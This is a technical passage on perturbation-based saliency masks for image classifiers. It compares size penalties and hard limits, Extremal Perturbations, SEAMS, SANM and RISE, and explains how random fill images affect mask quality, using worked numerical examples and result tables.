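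The same λ also gives different mask areas and probabilities on different images. In the four-patch example, with evidence 4, 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 0.3 kept 1.37 patches, or 34% of the image, and the probability was 0.85. If the patches carry evidence 2, 2, 1 and 1 instead, the same λ keeps two patches, or 50%, and the probability is 0.73.

### When a penalty and a constraint agree

Ramirez and colleagues prove that, for convex problems, penalising a mask's size is equivalent to limiting it. A problem is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two masks is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. Under mild conditions, the best mask within a size limit also minimises the loss plus λ times the size, for the right λ. The four-patch example is convex, so limiting the sum of the mask's values to 1.37 gives the same mask as setting λ to 0.3. That λ is the rate at which the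 loss would fall if the limit were slightly looser, so one generally has to solve the problem to find its value.

Neural networks are not convex, so a size limit may give a mask that no penalty weight λ can. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird only when it sees the beak and the eye together. The loss is 3.0 with neither part, 2.5 with one and 0.1 with both, and the penalty adds λ for each part shown. A one-part mask beats the empty mask only if λ is below 0.5, and it beats the two-part mask only if λ is above 2.4. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the best mask jumps from two parts to none as λ passes 1.45. Limiting the mask to one part gives the one-part mask directly.

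On a plot of the lowest possible loss against mask size, a fixed penalty can reach only the points that a string would touch if pulled tight beneath the curve. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which none of those points is useful. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead gives π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when c is above 1, which uses none of the allowance.

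Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, saw a similar jump in a real network, though they were removing network weights and not pixels. Over several orders of magnitude of the penalty coefficient, a ResNet-18 kept more than 80% of its parameters, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. Their alternative lets λ change during training:

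λ ← max(0, λ + η·(size − target))

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the network is too large and falls once it is within the target. This method reached the requested sizes reliably. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs with fixed penalties to come within one percentage point of a 50% target on a similar task. Seven runs are a nuisance when optimising a mask for one image, but a masking network must be trained in full for each run.

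Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for soft preferences. This weakens the argument for a fixed mask size, since hardly anyone needs a mask of exactly 10%. The firmer requirement is that the kept pixels suffice, while small size is a preference. One can instead look for the smallest mask that keeps the probability above, say, 0.9. This is close to Dabkowski and Gal's definition of the smallest sufficient region, and a probability threshold is easy to interpret.

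### Extremal Perturbations

Fong and colleagues use both kinds of constraint. Their method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes an area and searches for the mask of that area with the highest class score, using blur as the fill. It then repeats the search for other areas and picks the smallest one that reaches a chosen score.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template. For an image of N pixels, the template has (1 − a)·N zeros followed by a·N ones. The objective is

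maximise score(composite) − λ·‖sort(M) − template‖²

For example, with ten pixels and an area of 20%, the template is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with a value of 0.2 everywhere has the right sum, but its squared distance from the template is 8·0.04 + 2·0.64 = 1.6. A mask that fully keeps any two pixels and removes the rest has a distance of 0. The area term therefore penalizes uniform dimming, while the classifier's score determines which two pixels stay.

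This formula still contains a λ, but its exact value matters much less than it does with an L1 penalty. A very large λ here gives a mask of the requested area instead of emptying the mask, as a very large L1 weight does. Fong and colleagues start λ at 300 and double it twice during 1,600 steps.

They also remove the weight on smoothness. The search adjusts a coarse grid of values, each of which spreads into a soft-edged disc on the full-size mask. Where discs overlap, the mask takes approximately the highest value. This preserves values of 1, which averaging would lower.

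To choose a mask's size, Fong and colleagues try areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture and pick the smallest at which the masked picture scores at least as high as the original. This threshold is demanding, but a small mask can meet it because removing the surroundings sometimes raises the score. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping only about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image.

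The chosen areas vary widely. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, label the areas for a run of ImageNet pictures, and 58 of these labels give the following counts:

| Chosen area | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | Mousetrap, sturgeon |
| 10% | 17 | Sea snake, pickup |
| 20% | 27 | Cougar, table lamp |
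| 40% | 9 | Soup bowl, freight car |
| 60% | 1 | Brain coral |
| 80% | 1 | Vulture |

A fixed area of 20% would be too large for 20 of these pictures and too small for 11. If the area is too large, the search has to fill it with pixels that add little, and a nearly binary mask doesn't show which ones they are. If it is too small, the mask leaves out evidence that the classifier needs to reach its original score.

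Trying a range of mask areas reduces this problem, but the range still has to suit the pictures. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with smaller objects, Fong and colleagues used masks as small as 1.8% of the picture when testing whether their maps locate objects. An object that fills 0.5% of the picture would still take up less than a third of the smallest mask.

Fong and colleagues also claim that no mask smaller than the chosen one scores as high, but their procedure doesn't quite establish this. If the chosen area is 40%, the search at 20% failed, but nobody tried 30%, and a gradient search can miss the best mask of a given area. They do give some evidence that the searches work well. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards the chosen area, and frequent bad failures would probably have produced more drops.

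The new masks appear more stable than the 2017 masks, which sometimes missed the object or looked speckled. Fong and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between the L1 and TV terms probably contributed to these faults. However, the two sets of masks came from different networks, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the area constraint. The sweep also takes many more steps, 9,600 for six areas compared with 300 for a 2017 mask.

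### Controlling the average size

One can also control the average size and let individual masks vary. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) train a masking network with a removal objective and an L1 penalty. They set the penalty's weight λ by hand so that the masks mark about 50% of the pixels. They rejected a method that adapts λ automatically because it gives no control over the average size.

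Żołna and colleagues also report that the rule from the previous section, which applies the penalty only after a mask succeeds, avoids problems with small objects.

The 50% figure is a convention. It is large compared with the areas in the table above, partly because these masks are meant to mark all the evidence that any classifier could use, not just the minimum that one classifier needs. Finding a λ that gives this average still takes trial and error.

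### Counting pixels with L0 gates

In the four-patch example with λ = 0.3, the L1 penalty left patch 2 at a value of 0.37, which adds 37% of the penalty for keeping it fully. An L0 penalty counts the pixels with any value above 0, so it is the same whether the patch is kept partly or fully. Under L0, keeping any of patch 2 adds a penalty of 0.3, but even keeping all of it lowers the loss by only 0.264, so the best mask contains patch 1 alone.

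The difficulty is that a count has no useful slope. Changing a value from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same, so a gradient search gets no guidance. Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, solve this with a random gate for each pixel, known as a hard-concrete gate. A network gives each pixel a number q, and the gate's value z comes from a random number u between 0 and 1:

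s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + q) / β)

z = clip(1.2·s − 0.1, 0, 1)

Li and Ji set β to 2/3. The second line stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips the result back to that range, so z can be exactly 0 or 1. When q = 0, the gate is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time, and partly open otherwise.

The probability that a gate is at least partly open is about sigmoid(q + 1.6), which is 83% at q = 0 and 3% at q = −5. This probability changes smoothly with q, so the search can minimise the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of kept pixels.

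Li and Ji still multiply the expected number of open gates by a weight, and they use another weight for smoothness. Their gates measure the mask's size better but don't set it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues, who applied gates to network weights, did set the size by limiting the expected share of open gates.

### A hard limit in SSplain

*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) puts such a limit on image masks. It explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, using pictures that show the retina's blood vessels on a black background. It finds a mask that minimises the classification loss plus a TV penalty, subject to a limit on either the number of kept pixels (L0) or the sum of the mask's values (L1).

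They solve this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. It works with a main mask and two copies, and repeats three steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the main mask to lower the loss and the TV penalty while staying close to both copies.
2. One copy takes the main mask's values, plus a correction, and keeps only the largest ones up to the limit. The other copy clips its values to between 0 and 1.
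3. The corrections grow wherever the main mask and a copy still disagree, which pushes them together in the next round.

The L0 limit is easy to impose in step 2 because sorting the values and zeroing the smallest needs no gradient. The method returns the main mask after 50 rounds, and this mask meets the limit only as closely as the masks agree by then.

Sunger and colleagues set the limit at 50% of the non-black pixels. On 100 test images, the L0 version matched or outperformed the L1 version in every analysis. Their limits were closely matched because the L1 limit in each round was the sum of the values that the L0 version would have kept. This is modest evidence that limiting the number of pixels works better than limiting the sum of their values, at least for images of thin vessels.

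SSplain also did better than Extremal Perturbations, but SSplain's masks can contain only non-black pixels. Extremal Perturbations had the same target number of pixels and could use some of them on the background. SSplain still uses a smoothness penalty, with a weight of 0.00001, so it removes only one of the two weights.

### SANM's target distribution

SANM, described earlier, sets Beta(0.2, 0.5) as the target for the whole distribution of a mask's values. The penalty for missing it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

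The target has a mean of 0.2/0.7, which implies an average mask value of about 29%. It is less binary than one might expect, with about 51% of its values below 0.1, about 10% above 0.9, and the other 39% in between.

SANM fits a beta distribution to each mask from the mean and variance of its values, so the loss depends only on those two numbers. It doesn't account for which pixels are dark, which explains the loose masks on ultrasound pictures. If black background fills 70% of a picture, a mask that removes all of it and keeps the whole scan has a mean of 0.30, almost exactly the target, even though it doesn't single out any part of the scan.

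Formby and colleagues conclude that the target may need tuning for each task. They also suggest that the ultrasound task was too easy to give the mask generator much guidance, since an ordinary ResNet-18 already reached 95.8% accuracy. Counting only non-black pixels, as SSplain does, would remove the loophole, but it requires a background that a program can identify in advance.

A target of this kind also doesn't guarantee the mask's size, because SANM's other four losses can outweigh the KL term. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the average mask value was about 50%, compared with the 29% that the target implies.

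### SEAMS's adjustable budget

SEAMS builds the size into the formula for the mask, through the budget α that the search adjusts. In full, the formula has three steps, which start from a number ℓ for each pixel that can be positive or negative:

u = softplus(ℓ) = log(1 + e^ℓ)

ū = α·u / mean(u)

M = clip(ū, 0, 1)

The softplus function makes every score u positive, and the values ū average exactly α before clipping. The following table shows how raising pixel 1's score lowers the other pixels' values in a four-pixel image with α = 0.25, where pixels 2 to 4 keep a score of 1.

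| Score of pixel 1 | Mean score | Mask value of pixel 1 | Mask value of each other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 97 | 25 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The mask's values add up to 1 in every row, apart from rounding. If α were 0.5 in the last row, pixel 1 would be 1.94 before clipping and 1 afterwards. The values would then add up to 1.06, although the budget allows 2. The search can lower α to about 0.26 with almost no change to the mask, and doing so reduces the penalty of 2.0·α.

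An adjustable budget suits pictures and targets that need different amounts of evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues show this with a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Preserving the "ice cream" probability took a budget of 1.6%, and the mask fell on the white scoop. Preserving the "chocolate sauce" probability took 1.4%, and the mask fell on the brown drizzle. Preserving the network's overall summary of the picture took 10.5%, and the mask covered both the scoop and the drizzle. The smallest area in the ImageNet sweep of Extremal Perturbations was 5%, about three times the area needed for either class and about half the area needed for the summary.

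The term 2.0·α still contains a penalty weight. When no value reaches the clip, the average mask value equals α, and the term is exactly an L1 penalty on that average with a weight of 2.0. So the objection that λ has no natural unit applies here too. The squared error for a probability is at most 1, but for a list of several hundred numbers it adds up over all of them, so a weight of 2.0 does not mean the same thing in both cases.

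Trędowicz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of their own results. To preserve the summary, ViT-B/16 used a budget of 11.3% and the smaller ViT-S/16 used 8.6%. They attribute the difference to the larger network's summary having 768 numbers instead of 384. But the summary's length can't be the only factor, because ConvNeXt-Base has a summary of 1,024 numbers and used only 2.0%.

### Optimising every size at once

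In *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024), Singh and Namboodiri proposed a method that doesn't require choosing a mask size. They object that both L1 weights and the area in Extremal Perturbations need tuning to the dataset. Their method searches for an order in which to reveal the pixels, from most to least important, and evaluates that order using masks of all sizes together.

Each pixel has a score, which the method smooths over neighbouring pixels. Mask number k is then

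M_k = sigmoid(score − t_k)

The method uses the same threshold t_k for every pixel, set so that the size of mask k is k/K of the image. In the experiments K was 20, so the masks grew in steps of 5%. For the keep objective, the search maximises the sum of the class scores over all 20 composites. Pixels near the front of the order appear in more of the masks, so the sum is highest when the useful pixels come early. The last of the 20 masks is all ones whatever the order, so the search can't improve its result by keeping everything and doesn't need a size penalty.

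This approach requires every mask to contain all the smaller ones, because Singh and Namboodiri think an important region should stay important when more of the picture is visible. The drawback is that the best masks of different sizes may not fit inside one another. For example, if one patch is moderately informative alone and two others are decisive only together, the best one-patch mask is not part of the best two-patch mask. Extremal Perturbations searches for a mask of each size separately, so it can find both.

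Using equal steps also means choosing which mask sizes to test. The smallest mask covers 5% of the image, so the sum doesn't directly test the order within the first 5%, where SEAMS found masks that preserved a class probability. The result is a ranking, so anyone who wants a mask still has to choose a cutoff.

Singh and Namboodiri report better results than four gradient-based methods in 15 of 18 comparisons on small images, but their tests closely resemble their objective. They compare their maps with Extremal Perturbations only by eye, on a few ImageNet pictures, so the experiments don't show whether optimising all sizes works better than setting one size.

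## The case for random replacement images

A size penalty or limit controls how many pixels a mask keeps, but not how the classifier reacts to what replaces the rest. When every composite uses the same replacement image, the search can find masks that preserve the output partly because of that image. Using a new random replacement image at every step makes this effect unreliable.

### What a fixed fill allows

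The composite M·x + (1 − M)·r equals r + M·(x − r). If r never changes, the search can set each composite pixel to any value between the fill's and the photograph's. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if the fill is 0.5 grey and the original pixel is 0.9, a mask value of 0.25 produces 0.6. Over thousands of pixels, these in-between shades can form a pattern that a person can hardly see but that changes the classifier's output. Dabkowski and Gal's faint mask for the tabby cat was such a pattern.

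A mask with only the values 0 and 1 can't mix shades, but it still creates an outline. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that if the visible region on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label it "balloon". Gupta and colleagues note more generally that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal. A composite that keeps its label therefore doesn't prove that the kept pixels alone were responsible.

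A constant colour can also suggest a class by itself, as the green patch did for "giraffe", and grey may suggest fog or a road.

Blur adds less false evidence but leaves some of the real evidence behind, for example in pictures of seashores. Petsiuk and colleagues add that a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the broad areas of light and colour that remain. With a keep mask, the blurred surroundings can supply part of the evidence even though they are marked as removed.

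### Why redrawing the fill helps

Suppose the fill's value at one pixel varies from step to step, with mean m and standard deviation s. The composite pixel then has mean M·x + (1 − M)·m and standard deviation (1 − M)·s. With a fixed fill, s is 0 and the search controls the pixel exactly. With a random fill, a mask value of 0.25 leaves a standard deviation of 0.75s, which destroys any pattern that depends on exact shades. The search can control the pixel closely only where M is close to 1, and there the composite shows the original photograph.

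The type of random fill also matters. If each pixel gets independent noise, most of the noise cancels when the classifier combines neighbouring pixels. Over a 16 by 16 patch, the average noise has a sixteenth of the standard deviation of the noise in a single pixel. Independent noise therefore disrupts fine patterns but leaves a large removed area looking like a flat tone with some grain. To disrupt coarser clues, such as background colours, the fill must vary randomly from one region to another.

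Dabkowski and Gal's scheme works at both scales. Half the time, the fill is a copy of the picture, strongly blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation 10 pixels. The other half, it is a random colour with Gaussian noise added. The keep and removal terms of their objective each get their own random fill.

Switching at random between blurred and flat-colour fills, and varying the colour, discourages masks that work with only one fill. For example, a mask fails if it depends on the blurred remains of a seashore and a flat colour replaces them, or if it depends on a green background and the colour is red. This matters especially for a masking network, which trains on many thousands of pictures and so can easily adapt to any single fill. Dabkowski and Gal report that the random scheme greatly improved their masks.

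*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) combines random fills with the L1 penalty in one objective. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how much error, or distortion, results from storing less data. Here the distortion is the expected difference between the classifier's output on the original picture and its output on composites with random fills. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives the Euclidean distance between the two outputs as an example of this difference. The ideal version of the problem minimises the distortion subject to a limit on the number of kept pixels. The practical version replaces the limit with the L1 penalty and estimates the distortion by averaging over a sample of fills.

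Averaging over fills also changes what the explanation means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three definitions of a model's output when only some features are visible:

| Definition | What replaces the hidden pixels |
|---|---|
| Single-reference | One fixed image |
| Marginal | Random images, drawn without regard to the visible pixels |
| Conditional | Content that fits the visible pixels, in the proportions found in real data |

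The marginal and conditional definitions agree only if the features are independent, and pixels are not. If a mask keeps half of a dog's face, random fill may put a car door next to it, while conditional fill would nearly always add the other half of the face. Under random fill, the kept pixels therefore have to preserve the label against unrelated surroundings, which is a stricter test than preserving it in most real pictures.

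### Gupta and colleagues' method

Gupta and colleagues use a random picture from the training set as the fill, and call it a distractor. Their full objective is

L(M) = average of −log f(M·x + (1 − M)·r, a) + λ_TV·TV(M) + λ₁·sum(M)

where the average runs over distractors r. There is no removal objective and no masking network. For an ImageNet picture, the search works as follows:

1. It stores one unrestricted number w for each cell of a 56 by 56 grid and sets the cell's mask value to sigmoid(w), which always lies between 0 and 1.
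2. It enlarges the grid by a factor of four to 224 by 224, using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly.
3. It draws 10 distractors, builds 10 composites and averages their losses.
4. It adds the TV and L1 penalties and adjusts the numbers w with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.05.

The method repeats steps 1 to 4 for 2,000 iterations, so each mask requires 20,000 composites. Using new distractors in every iteration prevents the mask from adapting to a particular set of ten.

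The logarithm gives extra weight to distractors on which the mask fails. Suppose a mask yields a probability of 0.90 on nine distractors and 0.01 on the tenth. The average loss is 0.555, of which the tenth distractor contributes 0.461. A mask that yielded the average probability, 0.811, on all ten would have a loss of only 0.210. The search therefore favours masks that work against almost any background over masks that do very well against most but fail against a few.

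Some distractors belong to the class that the mask is meant to preserve, which makes the task easier because the fill itself contains evidence for the label. If the distractors came from CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about one in ten would have this problem. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the problem is negligible.

Gupta and colleagues set the L1 weight λ₁ to 0.00002 in their ImageNet experiments with a ResNet-18, and to 0.001 on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet input has 50,176 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024, so in both cases a mask that keeps the whole picture has a penalty of about 1. The loss rises by about as much when the label's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.36, so the penalty strongly favours a small mask if one can preserve the label.

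### Random fill against grey fill

Gupta and colleagues tested what the random replacement images contributed by rerunning their method with grey instead. They tested both versions on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier. Completeness measures how well the masks justify labels that the classifier accepts, and soundness measures how well the method avoids justifying labels that the classifier rejects.

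| Measure | Random training image | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Soundness (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | −0.90 | −0.35 |

The insertion test and the completeness and soundness scores all used grey fill. The grey-trained masks did worse than the masks trained with random fill, even though they were tested with the same fill used in their search. If random fill only improved masks for tests with random fill, the grey-trained masks should have done better.

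Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric crops the picture to the tightest box around the marked region, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it, so it doesn't use a fill. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the picture minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so small crops that the classifier still recognises score low. The grey-trained masks scored −0.35, the same as maps of random numbers.

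Grey fill scored better than random replacement images only on the deletion test. Gupta and colleagues think their method does poorly on this test because it has no removal objective. The test was also not very informative on these pictures, because maps of random numbers scored 0.45, better than either version of the method.

Some of random fill's gain over grey may come from larger masks. The grey version seems to have kept the other settings unchanged, including the L1 weight, and at a given weight random fill tends to produce larger masks. A larger mask puts more pixels into a useful order, which helps in tests that reveal the picture bit by bit. Comparing masks of equal size would separate the effect of mask size from that of the fill.

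Random fill also doesn't rule out misleading patterns by itself. When Gupta and colleagues kept the random distractors but optimised the mask at full resolution instead of on the coarse grid, soundness dropped from 0.84 to 0.58. Reducing the TV weight from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered it to 0.65. Both scores are below the 0.76 achieved with grey fill and smoother masks. Random fill improved soundness by 0.08 and the coarse grid improved it by 0.26, so smoothness did more than the fill to prevent masks for wrong labels.

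A further experiment on CIFAR-100 kept random distractors in the search and changed the fill only in the scoring. The completeness scores were:

| TV weight | Scored with grey | Scored with random images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Scoring with random images is stricter in every row, and the difference is largest for the roughest masks. This would make sense if rough masks form patterns against grey that help the classifier. That explanation is tentative because CIFAR-10 doesn't show the same trend. The difference there was 0.06 at a TV weight of 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.1.

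### Random fill still needs a size penalty

Random fill makes small masks harder to satisfy, so it strengthens the pull towards the whole image. The four-patch example, in which the patches carry evidence 4, 2, 1 and 0, shows this once every uncovered patch reveals a piece of distractor that subtracts 1 from the score:

p = sigmoid(−3 + kept evidence − number of uncovered patches)

The table gives the loss plus λ times the number of kept patches, so the column for λ = 0 is the loss alone.

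| Patches kept | p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 7.001 | 7.001 | 7.001 | 7.001 | 7.001 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 2.137 | 2.227 | 2.427 | 6.127 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.513 | 0.913 | 8.313 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.349 | 0.949 | 12.049 |
| All four | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.418 | 1.218 | 16.018 |

At λ = 0.1, the best all-or-nothing mask grows from patches 1 and 2 to patches 1, 2 and 3. It also gains one patch at each of the other positive values of λ. At λ = 0.01, for example, it grows from three patches to the whole image.

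Without a penalty, keeping the whole image is now strictly best. In the original example, keeping patch 4 made no difference at λ = 0 because the patch carries no evidence. Here, keeping it lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.018 because it covers part of the distractor.

Actual distractors vary, and this variation also favours keeping the whole image. Suppose the distractor behind patch 4 is neutral on average, adding 1 to the score half the time and subtracting 1 the other half. If the mask keeps only patches 1 to 3, the loss is 0.007 when the distractor raises the score and 0.049 when it lowers it, for an average of 0.028. The loss for the whole image is 0.018. Subtracting 1 from the score increases the loss more than adding 1 reduces it, so keeping patch 4 lowers the average loss by removing the uncertainty.

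This gives random fill a drawback that grey doesn't have to the same degree. Each patch is now worth its own evidence plus 1 for hiding the distractor, so the four patches are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. A mask that keeps patch 4 suggests that the patch supports the label, but the patch only hides competing evidence. If the distractor's main object tends to appear behind patch 4, the patch could be worth more than patch 3. Since photographs usually have their subject near the middle, filling with random training pictures probably adds to the reward for keeping the centre.

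Random photographs should discourage masks that dim the whole image evenly, which Formby and colleagues object to in the L1 penalty. With grey fill, a mask value of 0.4 everywhere produces the same picture at lower contrast, which a classifier may well still recognise. With a random photograph, the same mask blends the two pictures, and the random one has the larger share. The classifier is more likely to fail on this blend, which favours masks that concentrate the same total value in fully kept pixels.

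### Noise in place of photographs

Recent methods have used several milder sources of randomness. In EXP-CAM, the robustness term of Suhail and colleagues keeps the selected pixels and fills the rest of the image with Gaussian noise to test whether those pixels are sufficient. If they hold all the evidence needed, arbitrary changes elsewhere shouldn't alter the label.

The weight on this term varied widely between pictures. It was 1.5 times the weight on the ordinary cross-entropy term for the house finch, equal to it for the window shade and only a fifth of it for the Granny Smith apples. The apple mask was therefore under much less pressure to withstand a change of background, though readers can't tell this from the finished mask. Suhail and colleagues' ablation deals mainly with the area and smoothness terms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The noise term could not by itself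 stop a mask from growing to the whole image, because a mask that keeps everything hides all the noise.

Formby and colleagues chose SANM's matched noise because blacking out regions would make the composites very different from ordinary pictures. The noise roughly preserves their overall brightness and contrast. Their classifier also trains on the noisy composites, so it learns to handle them. On ImageNet it labelled 68.02% of the masked pictures correctly, compared with 69.76% of the whole ones.

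They also tested the masks on new backgrounds. They used object outlines to paste ImageNet objects onto scenes such as a beach, a forest and a city, then ran the classifier with and without its masks. Accuracy was 57.31% on the whole pictures and 59.97% on the masked ones. In one case, a separately trained ResNet-18 labelled a jay on a beach "sea lion", while SANM classified it correctly using its mask. The 2.66-point gain suggests that the masks removed some misleading background, but far from all of it.

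Noise of this kind contains no competing object, so it creates less pressure to enlarge the mask than a photograph does. It also makes the outline of the kept region easy to see, because the texture changes abruptly at the boundary. A visible outline could matter more than usual in SANM because the mask generator and the classifier train together. The classifier could in principle learn to associate certain mask shapes with certain labels, and new noise at every step wouldn't prevent that.

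### SEAMS's mix of distortion and blur

SEAMS creates its distractors from the picture itself. Trędowicz and colleagues wanted a method that needs no second set of images, which is convenient when the pictures are private medical scans. At each step, the program makes four distorted copies of the original. It rotates each copy by any angle, rescales it, applies a random swirl, changes its colours and covers parts of it with grey rectangles. It also makes blurred copies with a standard deviation of 15 to 25 pixels. The composite has three parts:

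composite = M·x + D·distorted copy + B·blurred copy

D = min(1 − M, α)

B = 1 − M − D

Here α is the adjustable budget that also limits the mask's average value. The distorted copy is meant to stop the mask from depending on loose traces of texture or colour. The blurred copy preserves the general layout of the scene. The program then slightly crops, rotates and recolours the whole composite before running the classifier, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions is unlikely to survive.

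Because α sets both the mask's size budget and the mix of the fill, the search also fades out the distractor when it lowers α to shrink the mask. Where a pixel is fully removed, the fill consists of a share α of the distorted copy and a share 1 − α of blur. The search starts at α = 0.25, where the fill is 75% blur. At the budgets of 1.0–1.7% that SEAMS reached for class probabilities, the fill is over 98% blur. A smaller budget therefore helps the search both through the size penalty and by making the background easier.

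Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much their masks depended on the blur by replacing it with grey after the search. The target was the probability of a single class, except in the last row, where it was the network's overall summary of the picture.

| Picture and measure | Grey fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel, class probability | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird), class probability | 0.261 | 1.000 |
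| Carousel, class probability | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Ten pictures, average class probability | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Ten pictures, similarity to the original summary | 0.740 | 0.918 |

The kept pixels were enough on either background for the carousel, but for the coucal they were enough only when surrounded by a blurred version of the rest of the picture. Trędowicz and colleagues describe the grey figures as conservative lower bounds, since the masks were never trained on grey, and say that the gap measures how much a mask relies on the low-frequency context in the blur. They therefore describe the masks as sufficient only together with the composite used in the search. This is fair, but it means that a SEAMS mask covering 1.5% of a picture may omit evidence that the classifier was still using.

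### Random mask shapes

RISE also uses randomness, but it randomises the mask's shape rather than the fill. It covers the picture with many random masks and records how the classifier's output changes. It doesn't optimise a mask, so it needs neither gradients nor a size penalty. Petsiuk and colleagues designed it for classifiers whose inner workings are unavailable.

To make each mask, RISE starts with a coarse grid and sets each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. It then enlarges the grid with bilinear interpolation and shifts it by a random number of pixels. RISE uses a coarse grid because masking single pixels at random could cause erratic changes in the output and would take many more samples. It always fills the removed pixels with 0.

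The score of a pixel is the expected output over all masks that keep it:

S(pixel) = E[f(M·x) | M(pixel) = 1]

With N random masks, RISE estimates this as

S(pixel) ≈ (1/(N·p)) · Σ f(Mᵢ·x)·Mᵢ(pixel)

The method adds up the masks, weighting each by the output it produced. A pixel gets a high score if the output is usually high when that pixel is visible. In one example, a ResNet-50 had found both sheep and a cow in a picture of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

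No search adapts the masks to the fill, so misleading patterns arise only by chance. A single random mask may still leave an oval that looks like a balloon, but it is only one of many in the average.

The formula has a different weakness in that it can give a nonzero score to a pixel that has no effect on the output. If a mask keeps that pixel independently of what happens to the others, the masks that keep it are an ordinary sample of all masks, so its score is the average output, E[f]. In the four-patch example without distractors, the average output over the sixteen masks is 0.560 if each patch is visible with probability 0.5.

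| Patch | Evidence | Average output when visible (RISE score) | Average output when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.676 | 0.445 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0 |

Patch 4 carries no evidence but still scores 0.560, nearly as much as patch 3. Unlike an L1 mask, a RISE map therefore never falls to 0 where the evidence is too weak. Drawing more random masks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this offset.

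The offset also differs from picture to picture. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, show one map with scores from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with scores from 0.375 to 0.550. No single threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. Their correction subtracts the average output when the pixel is hidden:

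S′(pixel) = E[f(M·x) | M(pixel) = 1] − E[f(M·x) | M(pixel) = 0]

which one can estimate from the same masks as

S′(pixel) ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(Mᵢ·x)·(Mᵢ(pixel) − p) / (p·(1 − p))

The last column of the table shows the corrected scores. Patch 4 now gets 0, and a pixel whose presence lowers the output would get a negative score. In practice, an irrelevant pixel next to an important one still gets a positive score, because the coarse grid usually covers or reveals the two together.

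When every pixel has the same probability p of being visible, the correction doesn't change the ranking, because the original score equals the average output plus (1 − p) times the corrected score. For patch 1, that is 0.560 + 0.5 × 0.653 = 0.887. Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, so they would give both maps the same result. The correction gives the map a meaningful zero, which a person needs to turn the map into a mask.

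*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) adopts the corrected definition but chooses its masks more selectively. It refines an existing saliency map by comparing the output when only a small square is visible with the output when only that square is hidden. The visible-only case is included partly to handle pictures with several important regions, such as a group of goldfish, where hiding one fish may change the output very little but showing it alone can reveal that it is sufficient.

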